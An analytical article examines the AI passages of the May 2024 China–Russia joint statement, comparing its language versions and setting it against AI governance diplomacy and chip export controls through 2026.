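# The AI provisions of the May 2024 China–Russia joint statement

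## The statement and what it says about AI

On 16 May 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Vladimir Putin of Russia signed a joint statement in Beijing on the partnership between their countries. Most of it concerns trade, energy, military security and regional conflicts, but one bullet and two paragraphs concern artificial intelligence (AI). In these passages, the two governments promise to work together on AI, express support for certain international forums, and object to measures that hold back AI in other countries. At the time, the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to both countries and leading several international initiatives on how states should govern and use AI. Whether the passages amount to a position against those policies depends a good deal on their wording, which lacks detail in places and differs between the language versions.

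### The document

Putin paid a state visit to China on 16 and 17 May 2024, the year the two countries marked 75 years of diplomatic relations. He held talks with Xi, met Premier Li Qiang and travelled to Harbin for a trade fair. The joint statement from the talks has ten numbered parts. Kremlin aide Yury Ushakov said it was more than 30 pages long, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

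Both governments published the statement at once. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) announced the signing that evening in *President Xi Jinping and Russian President Vladimir Putin Jointly Sign and Issue...*. The state news agency Xinhua released the Chinese text, and provincial newspapers such as Fujian Daily (2024) and Hubei Daily (2024) printed it the next day. The Kremlin posted the Russian text on its website, and Alexander Pikover (2024) cites that copy in *China's Policy in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*.

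The Chinese and Russian ambassadors to the United Nations then sent the statement to the Secretary-General with a short covering letter, and asked for it to be circulated in both the General Assembly and the Security Council (Fu and Nebenzia, 2024, *Letter dated 4 June 2024*). The UN issued it on 28 June as document A/78/945-S/2024/436. The United Nations' library record (2024) lists it in six languages. The English version, which is the UN translation, is the most convenient text for readers who know neither Chinese nor Russian.

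A joint statement is a political declaration by two governments. It is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. Circulating it at the UN does not change that, since any member state can ask the Secretary-General to circulate a letter. The wording fits this status, as the parties "declare the following" and do not provide for ratification or entry into force. They refer to other instruments for their legal commitments to each other, chiefly the 2001 friendship treaty. According to TASS, Putin told reporters that a separate package of intergovernmental, interagency and trade agreements would help achieve the statement's aims.

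### Where AI appears

The statement first mentions AI in Part III, a long list of fields for economic cooperation. The bullet on information and communication technologies lists AI first, followed by communications, software, the internet of things, open-source technology, network and data security, video games, radio frequencies, vocational education and research. The parties promise "mutually beneficial cooperation" in all of these but add nothing specific to AI.

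Pikover, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, argues that cooperation with China on information technology is a priority for Russia and that its inclusion in the statement is a sign of this. Inclusion alone is weak evidence, since the same list has bullets on soybeans, customs clearance and housing, and Part IV has one on Eurasian film awards. The two paragraphs in Part VII are better evidence that AI had some importance of its own.

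Part VII deals with security. It runs from nuclear strategy and missile deployments through biological, space and chemical weapons to terrorism and crime. The two AI paragraphs come next, directly before a passage on information security and internet governance. In the UN translation that Fu and Nebenzia transmitted, they contain seven groups of commitments and positions:

1. **Cooperation in general.** The parties agree to "strengthen exchanges and cooperation in the development, security and governance of AI".
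2. **Each other's proposals.** Russia welcomes the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 proposal of principles for governing AI internationally. China welcomes a Russian proposal of "governance guidelines in the field of AI".
3. **Consultations.** The parties agree to "establish and make good use of regular consultation mechanisms", with the aim of strengthening cooperation on AI and on open-source technologies, meaning software that anyone may inspect, use and alter.
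4. **Diplomacy.** They agree to "coordinate positions" when international bodies take up the regulation of AI, and to support each other's international conferences on the subject.
5. **Cyber risks.** They agree to cooperate against cybersecurity risks, "including those related to AI".
6. **Aims for the world at large.** They encourage the "healthy development" of AI, the sharing of its benefits, capacity-building (help for countries with little AI of their own to gain computing power, skills and data) and "proper handling of the military application of AI". They also support exchanges on AI in five named forums. These are the United Nations, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a Eurasian political and security body) and the International Organization for Standardization.
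7. **Restrictions.** They oppose the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to "maliciously obstruct" other countries' AI development and to block the global AI supply chain. Unilateral coercive measures are, in Chinese and Russian usage, sanctions and restrictions that a state imposes without the approval of the UN Security Council.

### How much the wording commits the parties to

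The statement's verbs differ in force. The parties use "agree" for what their own governments will do, which covers the general promise of cooperation, the consultations, the diplomatic coordination and the work on cyber risks. The consultations are the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because meetings either take place or do not. Officials of the two countries had already met in Beijing on 1 February 2024 to discuss military AI, as the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) reported in *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies*.

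"Encourage" is weaker. The parties use it for what the whole world should do about AI, and neither government undertakes to train anyone, share any particular benefit or limit any of its own military systems. "Oppose" records an objection, but the parties do not say how they would respond to a blocked supply chain or promise to supply each other with what a third country withholds. "Welcome" expresses polite approval of a proposal, and neither country undertakes to apply the other's principles.

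The AI passages include no funding figure, deadline, named body or means of verification. Vagueness is normal in documents of this kind, but the statement is more specific elsewhere. Part III sets 2024 as the date for approving a new investment plan and creates a subcommittee on Arctic shipping under the regular meetings of the two prime ministers. On biological weapons, the statement calls for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". The two countries later announced an AI working group in a joint declaration of 22 August 2024, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

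The statement also does not mention testing AI models, accidents with them or people losing control of them. The only risks it mentions are cybersecurity risks, apart from whatever the phrase about military uses may cover. Earlier the same month, during Xi's state visit to France of 5–7 May 2024, China and France had adopted a joint declaration on AI and global governance (Chinese text in Kankanews, 2024). In it the two countries acknowledged both potential and existing risks from AI and committed themselves to taking effective measures against them and promoting safe, reliable and trustworthy systems. China was evidently willing to sign language on the risks of the technology itself. It is hard to tell from the texts why none of that language reappeared in the Beijing statement. Russia may have had little interest in it, or the drafters may have seen no need for it in a document about the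 bilateral partnership.

Neither AI paragraph mentions the United States, although the parties criticise it by name elsewhere in the statement. Earlier in Part VII they accuse it of undermining strategic stability, condemn its missile deployments and call on it to refrain from threatening biological activities. In Part X they criticise its Indo-Pacific Strategy and its "hegemonic actions" in north-east Asia, and blame it jointly with NATO for the state of Afghanistan. On AI they object to conduct without saying whose it is. Most readers in 2024 could easily have inferred that the United States was meant, since its controls on advanced chips were the most prominent measures of the kind. But the general wording lets any country short of chips or software support the objection without joining a complaint against the United States.

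### The Chinese and Russian texts

The statement has Chinese and Russian originals. The UN's English translation follows the Chinese closely, so it misses some features of the Russian. The table compares the UN wording with the Chinese text printed in Hubei Daily and an unofficial English translation of the Russian text from Euro2day, a Greek news site.

| UN translation | Chinese text, translated literally | Russian text, unofficial English |
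|---|---|---|
| "agree to strengthen exchanges and cooperation" | "are willing to" (愿, *yuan*) | "intend to" |
| "development, security and governance" | the same, with 安全 (*anquan*) for "security" | "development, security and regulation" |
| "governance guidelines in the field of AI" | "governance guidelines" (治理准则) | "ethical principles" in the Russian Code of Ethics for AI |
| "sharing of the benefits of AI" | "sharing the dividends of AI" | development "for the benefit of humanity" |
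| against "the use of technological monopolies" to obstruct others | the same | against "the monopolization of technology" |

The English "agree" in the first row obscures a distinction in the Chinese. The Chinese drafters wrote that the parties are "willing" to strengthen cooperation on AI, and kept 同意 (*tongyi*, "agree") for the consultations and for joint work on cyber risks. The UN translators used "agree" in all three places. The Russian version makes a similar distinction, with "intend" for the general cooperation and "agreed" for the consultations, but on cyber risks the parties are only "ready" to act together. Because this comparison relies on translation, single verbs in the Russian column should be read with some caution. But both versions indicate that the broad promise of cooperation is softer than it looks in English, and softer than the promise of consultations.

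The differences of substance are easier to rely on. In the Chinese text, and so in the UN translation, China welcomes unspecified Russian guidelines, while in the Russian text it welcomes Russia's promotion of principles from the Russian Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence. The code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, describes it as nonbinding, voluntary and applicable only to civil developments. The Russian proposal that China welcomed therefore doesn't cover military AI or place a legal duty even on companies that sign up to it, though an English reader could easily take "governance guidelines" to mean something weightier.

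The Russian version's objection to restrictions is broader than the Chinese version's. In the Chinese, the two governments oppose using monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct other countries and cut supply chains. In Euro2day's rendering of the Russian, they separately oppose the monopolisation of technology, coercive measures that maliciously curb AI in individual states, and the disruption of AI supply chains. On that reading, a company or country with a dominant position in chips would be objectionable even if it sold to everyone. On benefits, the Chinese version goes further. It refers to sharing dividends, which implies that some countries have gains that others should receive, whereas the Russian refers to development for humanity's benefit, which places no obligation on anyone in particular.

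Chinese ordinarily uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", as Russian does with *bezopasnost*. In English-language discussion of AI, safety usually means preventing harm that a system causes through its own faults or behaviour, while security means protection against attackers, theft or hostile states. The first AI paragraph could therefore equally well be read as promising cooperation on AI safety rather than AI security.

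Other Chinese documents of the period use *anquan* for both safety and security. The China–France declaration lists it beside "reliable" and "trustworthy" as a quality of AI systems, where "safe" is the natural translation. The official English of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says countries should put "equal emphasis on development and security", and the Chinese text, which China (2025) resubmitted to a UN science panel, uses *anquan* for "security". The joint statement pairs development with *anquan* in a similar way, and does so in a part on international security, next to a paragraph on cyber risks. Both points favour the UN translators' choice of "security". A wider meaning is possible, and Chinese officials could fairly invoke it if they wished to raise safety with Russia, but the word alone is poor evidence that the two governments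 had agreed to discuss safety.

### What was new in 2024

China and Russia have long issued such statements. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), in *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, cites examples from 1997, 2005 and 2008, and treats the statements of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 as a series that shows the relationship intensifying. The two statements immediately before the 2024 text came from Putin's visit to Beijing on 4 February 2022 and Xi's visit to Moscow in March 2023. The USC US-China Institute reproduces the first as *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations* (2022). The second was also circulated at the UN with a covering letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 March 2023* (2023).

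Neither of them could have contained Russia's welcome for the Global AI Governance Initiative, because China did not publish the Initiative until October 2023. By May 2024, Russia could endorse it and China could reciprocate. The two governments had not yet said which institution should lead on AI. In the 2024 statement, they affirmed a "leading role" for the United Nations in making rules on international information security, but the AI paragraphs list the UN only as the first of five forums. In the statement that Xi and Putin signed in Moscow on 8 May 2025, they supported a central role for the UN in the governance of AI itself, as Xinhua (2025) reported in *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance*.

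## Who should set the rules for AI

On governance, the two governments mostly refer to other documents and bodies. Russia welcomes a Chinese initiative, China welcomes Russian guidelines, and both support exchanges in five forums. Whether this is an alternative to US-led rule-making depends on what the documents contain and what China and Russia were doing elsewhere in the same weeks.

### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

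Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Two weeks later, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Initiative is a short text with a preamble and eleven proposals, and like a joint statement, it is not binding.

Western governments could have signed much of China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In the official English text on its Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, China calls for AI systems to be tested according to their risk, for AI that people can explain, review and trace, and for AI that "always remains under human control". China also calls for personal data to be protected and for developers to avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. It wants companies, research institutes and civil organisations to take part in governance alongside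 governments.

The proposals on sovereignty and equality are more distinctively Chinese. China proposes that anyone who supplies AI products abroad should obey the receiving country's laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". It also says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. "Social system" is the usual Chinese diplomatic term for the difference between states like China and liberal democracies, so China is in effect claiming that a country's form of government shouldn't count against it. China also objects to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI.

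China wants developing countries to have more say in governing AI. It supports discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but does not say what powers the institution would have.

Very little of the Initiative reached the 2024 statement except through Russia's one-line welcome. The AI paragraphs repeat the Initiative's complaint about "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" almost word for word, and they share its interest in capacity-building and careful military use. They leave out human control, testing by risk level and the proposed UN institution. They also leave out the objection to exclusive groups, which is the Initiative's sharpest criticism of US-led clubs for AI governance and the part that bears most directly on who makes the rules. The statement objects to "closed and exclusive bloc structures" elsewhere, but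 in reference to military alliances in Asia.

### The Russian guidelines

Only the Russian text specifies the guidelines, which it identifies as the principles in Russia's AI ethics code. This establishes what Russia was offering but leaves some doubt about what China endorsed, because the Chinese version never mentions the code.

Leading Russian technology companies adopted the code in 2021. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises a set of non-binding Russian principles from October 2021 that closely matches the code. Under these principles, protecting people's interests and rights comes first, humans are always responsible for what AI systems do, and developing AI takes priority over competition. A manager from Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, chairs the commission that oversees the code, which includes members from Yandex, the telecoms company MTS and several universities.

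The presidents exchanged a Chinese proposal on how states should deal with each other over AI and a Russian code on how developers and users should behave. A government could accept every principle in the Russian code without having a view on whether the UN, the G7 or anybody else should write international rules.

Russia has nonetheless tried to spread the code abroad. Thirty-three organisations from 22 countries joined it at Russia's Global Digital Forum in 2025, according to *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025), an announcement by the AI Alliance, the Russian industry association that developed the code. That brought the code to more than 900 signatories, including more than 80 foreign companies. The total on the *AI Ethics Code* website has since reached 1,294.

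China's welcome seems to have had little effect on Chinese participation in the code. The AI Alliance lists the newcomers' countries, mostly in Africa and Asia, and China is not among them. The code's international expert council has 40 members from 23 countries, including Portugal, Britain and Argentina, but none from China. Some of the earlier foreign signatories may be Chinese companies, but the Chinese government could have arranged a more visible presence if it wanted its companies to adopt the code.

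### The forums named and left out

The United States takes a full part in three of the five forums the statement lists, so the list hardly describes a rival system. The three are the UN, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Organization for Standardization. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has been the ITU's secretary-general since January 2023, after defeating a Russian candidate for the post.

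Only BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization leave out the United States, and their members are not united against Western initiatives. India, which belongs to both, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did BRICS members Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

The joint statement mentions neither the AI safety summits nor the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Neither China nor Russia had any reason to promote the G7's work, since China has never been a member and the other members shut Russia out in 2014 after its annexation of Crimea. The omission of the summits is more notable, because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration and another summit was five days away. But China could hardly have expected Russia to endorse a process in which Russia had no part.

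Other omissions suggest that the drafters did not weigh the list very carefully. They left out UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, although its members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. They also left out the G20. Neither omission can have been a snub, because the two governments praise both bodies elsewhere in the statement, calling UNESCO a "universal platform". The English list that Fu and Nebenzia sent to the UN also ends "and on other platforms", which leaves room for the summits or any other forum.

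### What China and Russia were doing in the same weeks

The statement came in the middle of a busy spring for AI diplomacy.

| 2024 | Event | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | UN General Assembly adopts a US-sponsored resolution on AI | co-sponsor | joined the consensus |
| 6 May | China–France declaration on AI | signed | not involved |
| 14 May | US–China talks on AI in Geneva | took part | not involved |
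| 21–22 May | AI summit in Seoul | attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement | absent |
| 21 May | Seoul agreement to link national AI safety institutes | not a party | not a party |

The March resolution was the General Assembly's first on AI in general. It covered only civilian uses and called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, respect for human rights and help for developing countries. More than 120 states joined the United States as sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means Russia did not request one. If the US-led initiative in question is this resolution, the 2024 statement does not oppose it. China had co-sponsored the American text eight weeks earlier, and both documents aimed to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries.

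The declaration with France went further. Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024) summarizes it briefly in English, but the more relevant passages are in the Chinese text. There, China and France welcomed the Bletchley Declaration by name and said they wanted the various governance frameworks to be compatible. China also said it was willing to attend France's 2025 summit and help prepare it. Ten days later, China signed a text with Russia that included none of this. Nothing in the second text contradicts the first, though, and the simplest explanation is that China agreed with each partner on what that partner would accept.

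The US–China talks on AI in Geneva took place two days before Xi and Putin signed the joint statement. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in California in November 2023. Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, names officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department on the American side. China sent representatives from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. This range of agencies suggests that China took the meeting seriously. The Chinese delegates said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and complained about US technology restrictions. Both positions fit the joint statement well.

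The Seoul summit is better evidence of a divide. China sent a delegation to the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement, though 27 countries and the European Union did. At the leaders' session, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The United States initially led the network that grew out of this agreement, and neither China nor Russia was a member. The China–Russia statement can't have been a response to the network, which did not yet exist on 16 May. At most, one can say that the American side was forming the kind of small group China had objected to in October.

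China's attendance at Western-led meetings arguably proves little, because China gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley Declaration, and attending let it follow the discussion and avoid looking isolated. The joint statement with Russia proves equally little, since China gave up nothing by signing that either. In those months, China kept a place in every process that would have it and promoted its own Initiative in each. I would not call that opposition to US-led governance or support for it.

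Russia's position was different because it had no place in most of these processes. It was absent from Bletchley and Seoul, and in 2022 it had lost its membership of the Council of Europe, whose treaty on AI came up for adoption the day after Xi and Putin signed the statement. Pikover attributes Russia's interest in working with China on information technology to what he calls attempts to isolate the country and push it to the periphery of the world. China supported the forums listed in the statement by preference, whereas Russia had a seat in few others and so had little choice.

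### Chinese initiatives and vocabulary

Marcin Przychodniak, an analyst at PISM, compared the wording of the joint statements from 2022 to 2025. He found that they mention China by name more often than Russia, frequently use specifically Chinese rhetoric, and contain many references to Chinese policy initiatives. He takes this as a sign that China dominates the relationship as a whole and can impose its own vision of what the two countries do together.

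Przychodniak worked from the Chinese versions and produced the word counts with a free online tool. Relying on the Chinese versions is a weakness, because they are likely to favor Chinese phrasing. The Russian version of the 2024 AI paragraphs is more evenly balanced, since it names a Russian code next to the Chinese Initiative.

His conclusion still fits the AI provisions, and the next statement supports it. Xinhua reported that when Xi and Putin met in Moscow in May 2025, Russia praised China's work on a UN resolution about AI capacity-building, welcomed a Chinese action plan on the same subject, and offered to cooperate through a China-led group at the UN and a Chinese AI centre for BRICS. China promised to support Russia's Global Digital Forum in return for Russian support for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The statement no longer mentioned the Russian code. The AI paragraph in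 the full Chinese text, *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), does not name the Initiative either, but by then China had newer projects for Russia to welcome.

### From capacity-building to a new organisation

The first of those projects came six weeks after the 2024 statement. On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building, in which it urged rich countries to narrow the AI gap with poorer ones. The United States backed the resolution, Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. China and the United States had each supported the other's resolution within four months. China followed with a Group of Friends, an informal circle of supportive states at the UN, which held its first meeting on 3 December 2024,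 according to the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024).

Russia and China were less united at the UN than their joint statements imply. In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad programme of UN reform. In its annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. Russia tried at the last moment to add a clause to the Pact against UN interference in domestic affairs. Only six other countries sided with it in the vote, and China was not one of them. In May, the two governments had promised to coordinate their positions on AI regulation in international bodies. Their split over the Pact did not strictly break that promise, because the Pact covered far more than AI, but it came in the year's most important UN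 negotiation for AI governance.

China has since made the Compact part of its own programme. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the resolution that created the panel and the dialogue a significant step forward. In July 2026, an action plan on AI ethics was released in Shanghai under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes it as drawn up within the framework of the Pact and the Compact. The following month, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs appeared at an event in Xi'an with the UN's deputy secretary-general, whom Sun (2026) greeted first among the guests in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*.

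The two governments took a clearer position on who should set the rules for AI in their 2025 statement than in the 2024 one. They now gave the UN a central role, on the conditions that governance respect national sovereignty and that AI not become a geopolitical tool with which certain countries maintain hegemony. They also moved the AI paragraph from the passages on weapons, crime and cyber risks to the part on the UN and the international order.

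The United States had begun to reject this position. The Trump administration has been much less supportive of international work on AI than Biden's was. China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not, which Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance noted in a headline. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the new scientific panel, while China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour.

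When Xi and Putin signed the 2024 statement, China, Russia and the United States all supported AI work at the UN, and the United States had just led the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. Two years later, the same support put China and Russia at odds with the United States, mostly because American policy had changed. A reader looking back from 2026 could easily overestimate how much the 2024 text opposed the American position.

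Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China set it up in Shanghai a year later. Russia had welcomed the plan in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026). Russia also "welcomed" the Initiative in 2024, and the word commits it to no more now than it did then. Membership would normally bring duties and costs.

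The new organisation comes closer to a rival structure than anything in the 2024 statement, in which the two governments proposed no institution. It is also slightly at odds with their support for the UN. In 2023 China wanted a governing institution to be discussed within the UN framework, but the Shanghai organisation is not a UN agency. China can argue that the organisation complements the UN, and that may well be true of practical help to poorer countries. The argument would be harder to make if the organisation began to write rules.

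China is also still willing to talk to the United States directly. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office, but in May 2026, the month of Putin's visit, they agreed to open a new dialogue on AI, which does not include Russia.

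## Technology restrictions and the promise to cooperate

In the last and most pointed sentence about AI in the 2024 statement, the two governments oppose the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to "maliciously obstruct" other countries' AI and to block the global AI supply chain. The drafters borrowed from the Global AI Governance Initiative but rearranged the wording. In the Initiative's Chinese text, China accused exclusive groups of malicious obstruction, whereas in the joint statement the two governments object to obstruction through monopolies and coercive measures.

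### What the sentence covers

Neither government defined "technological monopoly". In May 2024 the obvious candidates were Nvidia, the American designer of most chips for training large AI models; TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactured those chips; and ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The US government has leverage over TSMC and ASML because both depend on American technology. The Russian text contains a broader objection to dominance itself, which Russian state media have since taken up. Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026) objects to control by a small group of Western governments and "tech giants".

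Nearly every national export control, including China's own, is a unilateral coercive measure in the Chinese and Russian sense, because it lacks Security Council approval. "Coercive" also suggests pressure on a government to change its behaviour. That describes the sanctions on Russia fairly well, since Western governments imposed them over the war in Ukraine. It describes the chip controls on China less well, because in 2024 the United States wanted to keep the chips from China and was not offering to lift the controls in return for anything.

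The word "maliciously" makes the objection depend on motive. China and Russia also control exports, so without that word they would have condemned their own licensing systems. They don't say how to judge whether a restriction is malicious, so each can call its own restrictions security measures and American ones obstruction, and the United States can do the reverse.

Other parts of the statement support this reading. In the text that Fu and Nebenzia sent to the UN, the parties reaffirm their export control obligations under the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but oppose the "politicization and weaponization" of such controls. They endorse a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which China first sponsored in 2021 over Western opposition. They also reject "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying American law to foreign companies, and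 "small yard, high fence" barriers between countries. Biden's officials used the latter phrase to describe strict controls on a small number of technologies. China and Russia use it as an accusation, but in a passage on regional security, not in the AI paragraphs.

### The American controls

The US Commerce Department introduced its chip controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence, which they were unlikely to get, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. The department measured computing power by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800.

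Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same computing power but slower links. In October 2023 the department closed this gap by replacing the test of link speed with one for computing power relative to chip size. It also required licences for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to a few dozen other countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400 for computing power.

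The department also controls the machines for making advanced chips, and its rules apply to foreign goods. A factory outside the United States that uses American tools or software to make a listed chip needs an American licence to sell it to China. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for trade judges. The case had not moved past consultations when Xi and Putin met.

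The restrictions on Russia are much broader and were not designed with AI in mind. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies stopped exports to Russia of most semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment, including ordinary ones. The United States also blocked dealings with Sberbank, which develops one of Russia's leading AI models. In December 2023 President Biden added secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners who deal with sanctioned parties. Foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's defence industry could lose access to the American financial system. In June 2024, four weeks after the joint statement, the US Treasury extended this threat to foreign banks that dealt with Sberbank and many other sanctioned companies.

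The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. President Trump's administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 scores almost 16,000 on the performance measure in US export rules, more than three times the limit. Controls on Nvidia's best chips and on advanced chipmaking machines were still in force in late 2026. The US has not eased its chip controls on Russia in a comparable way, and in May 2026 China and Russia were still calling for the removal of sanctions.

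### The case for the controls, and China's own restrictions

The United States justifies restricting chip exports to China by arguing that advanced chips have military as well as civilian uses. The same processors can train a chatbot, help design weapons, sift intelligence or break codes, and China has an official policy of sharing technology between its companies and its armed forces. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, the seller can't tell who uses it. The case for restricting exports to Russia is simpler, because investigators have repeatedly found Western electronics in the missiles and drones that Russia fires at Ukraine.

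This is a good reason for some controls on China, but it doesn't fully rebut the charge of obstruction. Most of the chips over the limit would have gone to commercial users. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, which is close to an admission that the controls were partly meant to slow China down. A government may reasonably want to stay ahead of a military rival, so that aim isn't evidence of malice.

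The H200 decision is harder to defend on security grounds. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US government does not make it safer. Supporters argue that sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said of the H20 in July 2025 that he wanted them "addicted" to it, a clear example of what China means by using a monopoly.

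China has used its own dominant positions in much the same way. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, and has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2023 it banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets. Both measures were in force when Xi signed the joint statement, but neither had much to do with AI processors. Later measures were more closely related. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rules included special reviews for export applications connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses. China suspended these rules in November 2025 as part of a truce with the United States, but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April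 for seven rare earths.

China replies that its controls are lawful, apply to all countries and are not bans, since civilian buyers can obtain licences. It also says it is responding to American abuse. This defence is partly convincing for the 2023 licensing requirements, but not for December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony specifically to the United States. In its October 2025 rules, China also claimed authority over trade between foreign companies, which it and Russia had condemned as long-arm jurisdiction.

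Russia has also faced technology restrictions. In December 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that China had barred exports of its Loongson processors to Russia because of their military uses.

### How the wording changed

| Joint statement | What the parties oppose on AI | What they oppose in trade generally |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | monopolies and coercive measures that obstruct other countries' AI or block its supply chain | politicised export controls, unilateral sanctions, long-arm jurisdiction |
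| May 2025 | AI as a "geopolitical tool" for hegemony; malicious disruption of its supply chain | abuse of tariffs and of export controls |
| May 2026 | AI as a "geopolitical tool" for keeping a dominant position | unilateral and secondary sanctions, discriminatory tariffs |

In May 2025 the two governments dropped "technological monopolies" from the AI paragraph. They kept the complaint about supply chains and added one about the politicisation of science and technology, as Xinhua reported. In a separate passage on trade in that year's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, they condemned the abuse of export controls alongside tariffs. A few weeks earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the H20 chip, and China had restricted exports of seven rare earths.

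The 2026 version is shorter. TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance* quotes its objection to using AI as a geopolitical tool. The AI passage in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation* contains the same objection but doesn't mention AI supply chains. The parties defend supply chains only in general terms, under trade. The complaint had therefore shifted from what other countries withhold to how they use AI.

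The stronger position of Chinese AI companies, or the partial reopening of chip sales, would explain the change at least as well as Trump's visit to Beijing a few days earlier. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, credits the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. But the same joint statement attacks the American "Golden Dome" missile shield by name, so China was not holding back criticism of the United States in general.

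### The working group

The clearest follow-up to the 2024 statement's promise to cooperate was a communiqué that prime ministers Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin issued when they met in Moscow on 21 August 2024. They announced an AI working group to exchange experience on regulation and industrial uses, according to Digital Policy Alert. They also promised to support work on AI among the BRICS countries, including joint research, as China's State Council (2024) reported.

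The group was to sit under an existing subcommission on communications and information technology. Sviaz's *Russia and China discussed development of the ICT industry* (2021) describes the subcommission's twentieth meeting, at which a Russian deputy minister and the chief economist of China's industry ministry led the two sides. The AI group therefore had an established parent body and officials to run it.

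Neither government appears to have published an account of any meeting of the group. It may have met without publicity, or the subcommission may have handled its business. Still, comparable groups leave some record of their meetings. In May 2026 Russia's Ministry of Science and Higher Education sent out a letter with the date, place and draft agenda for the seventeenth meeting of a separate group on high technology and innovation.

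The prime ministers returned to AI at their meeting in St Petersburg on 21 October 2026. Ruslan Grudtsinov (2026) reported in the Russian parliament's newspaper that they agreed to track the technology's development together and exchange experience of regulating it, while respecting each country's right to make its own rules. This is close to the job they had given the working group two years before. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) lists AI, biotechnology and the digital economy as new drivers of development, which is also a statement of intent.

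Progress on software has been just as slow. In 2024 Xi and Putin agreed to establish regular consultations on AI and open-source technologies. In May 2026 they agreed only to explore the possibility of a mechanism for cooperation on software, including open-source software. The 2024 statement had already listed software and open source among the fields for cooperation, although *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence*, a newsletter post by fromcyberia on Russian digital policy, calls software development a new area for the two countries.

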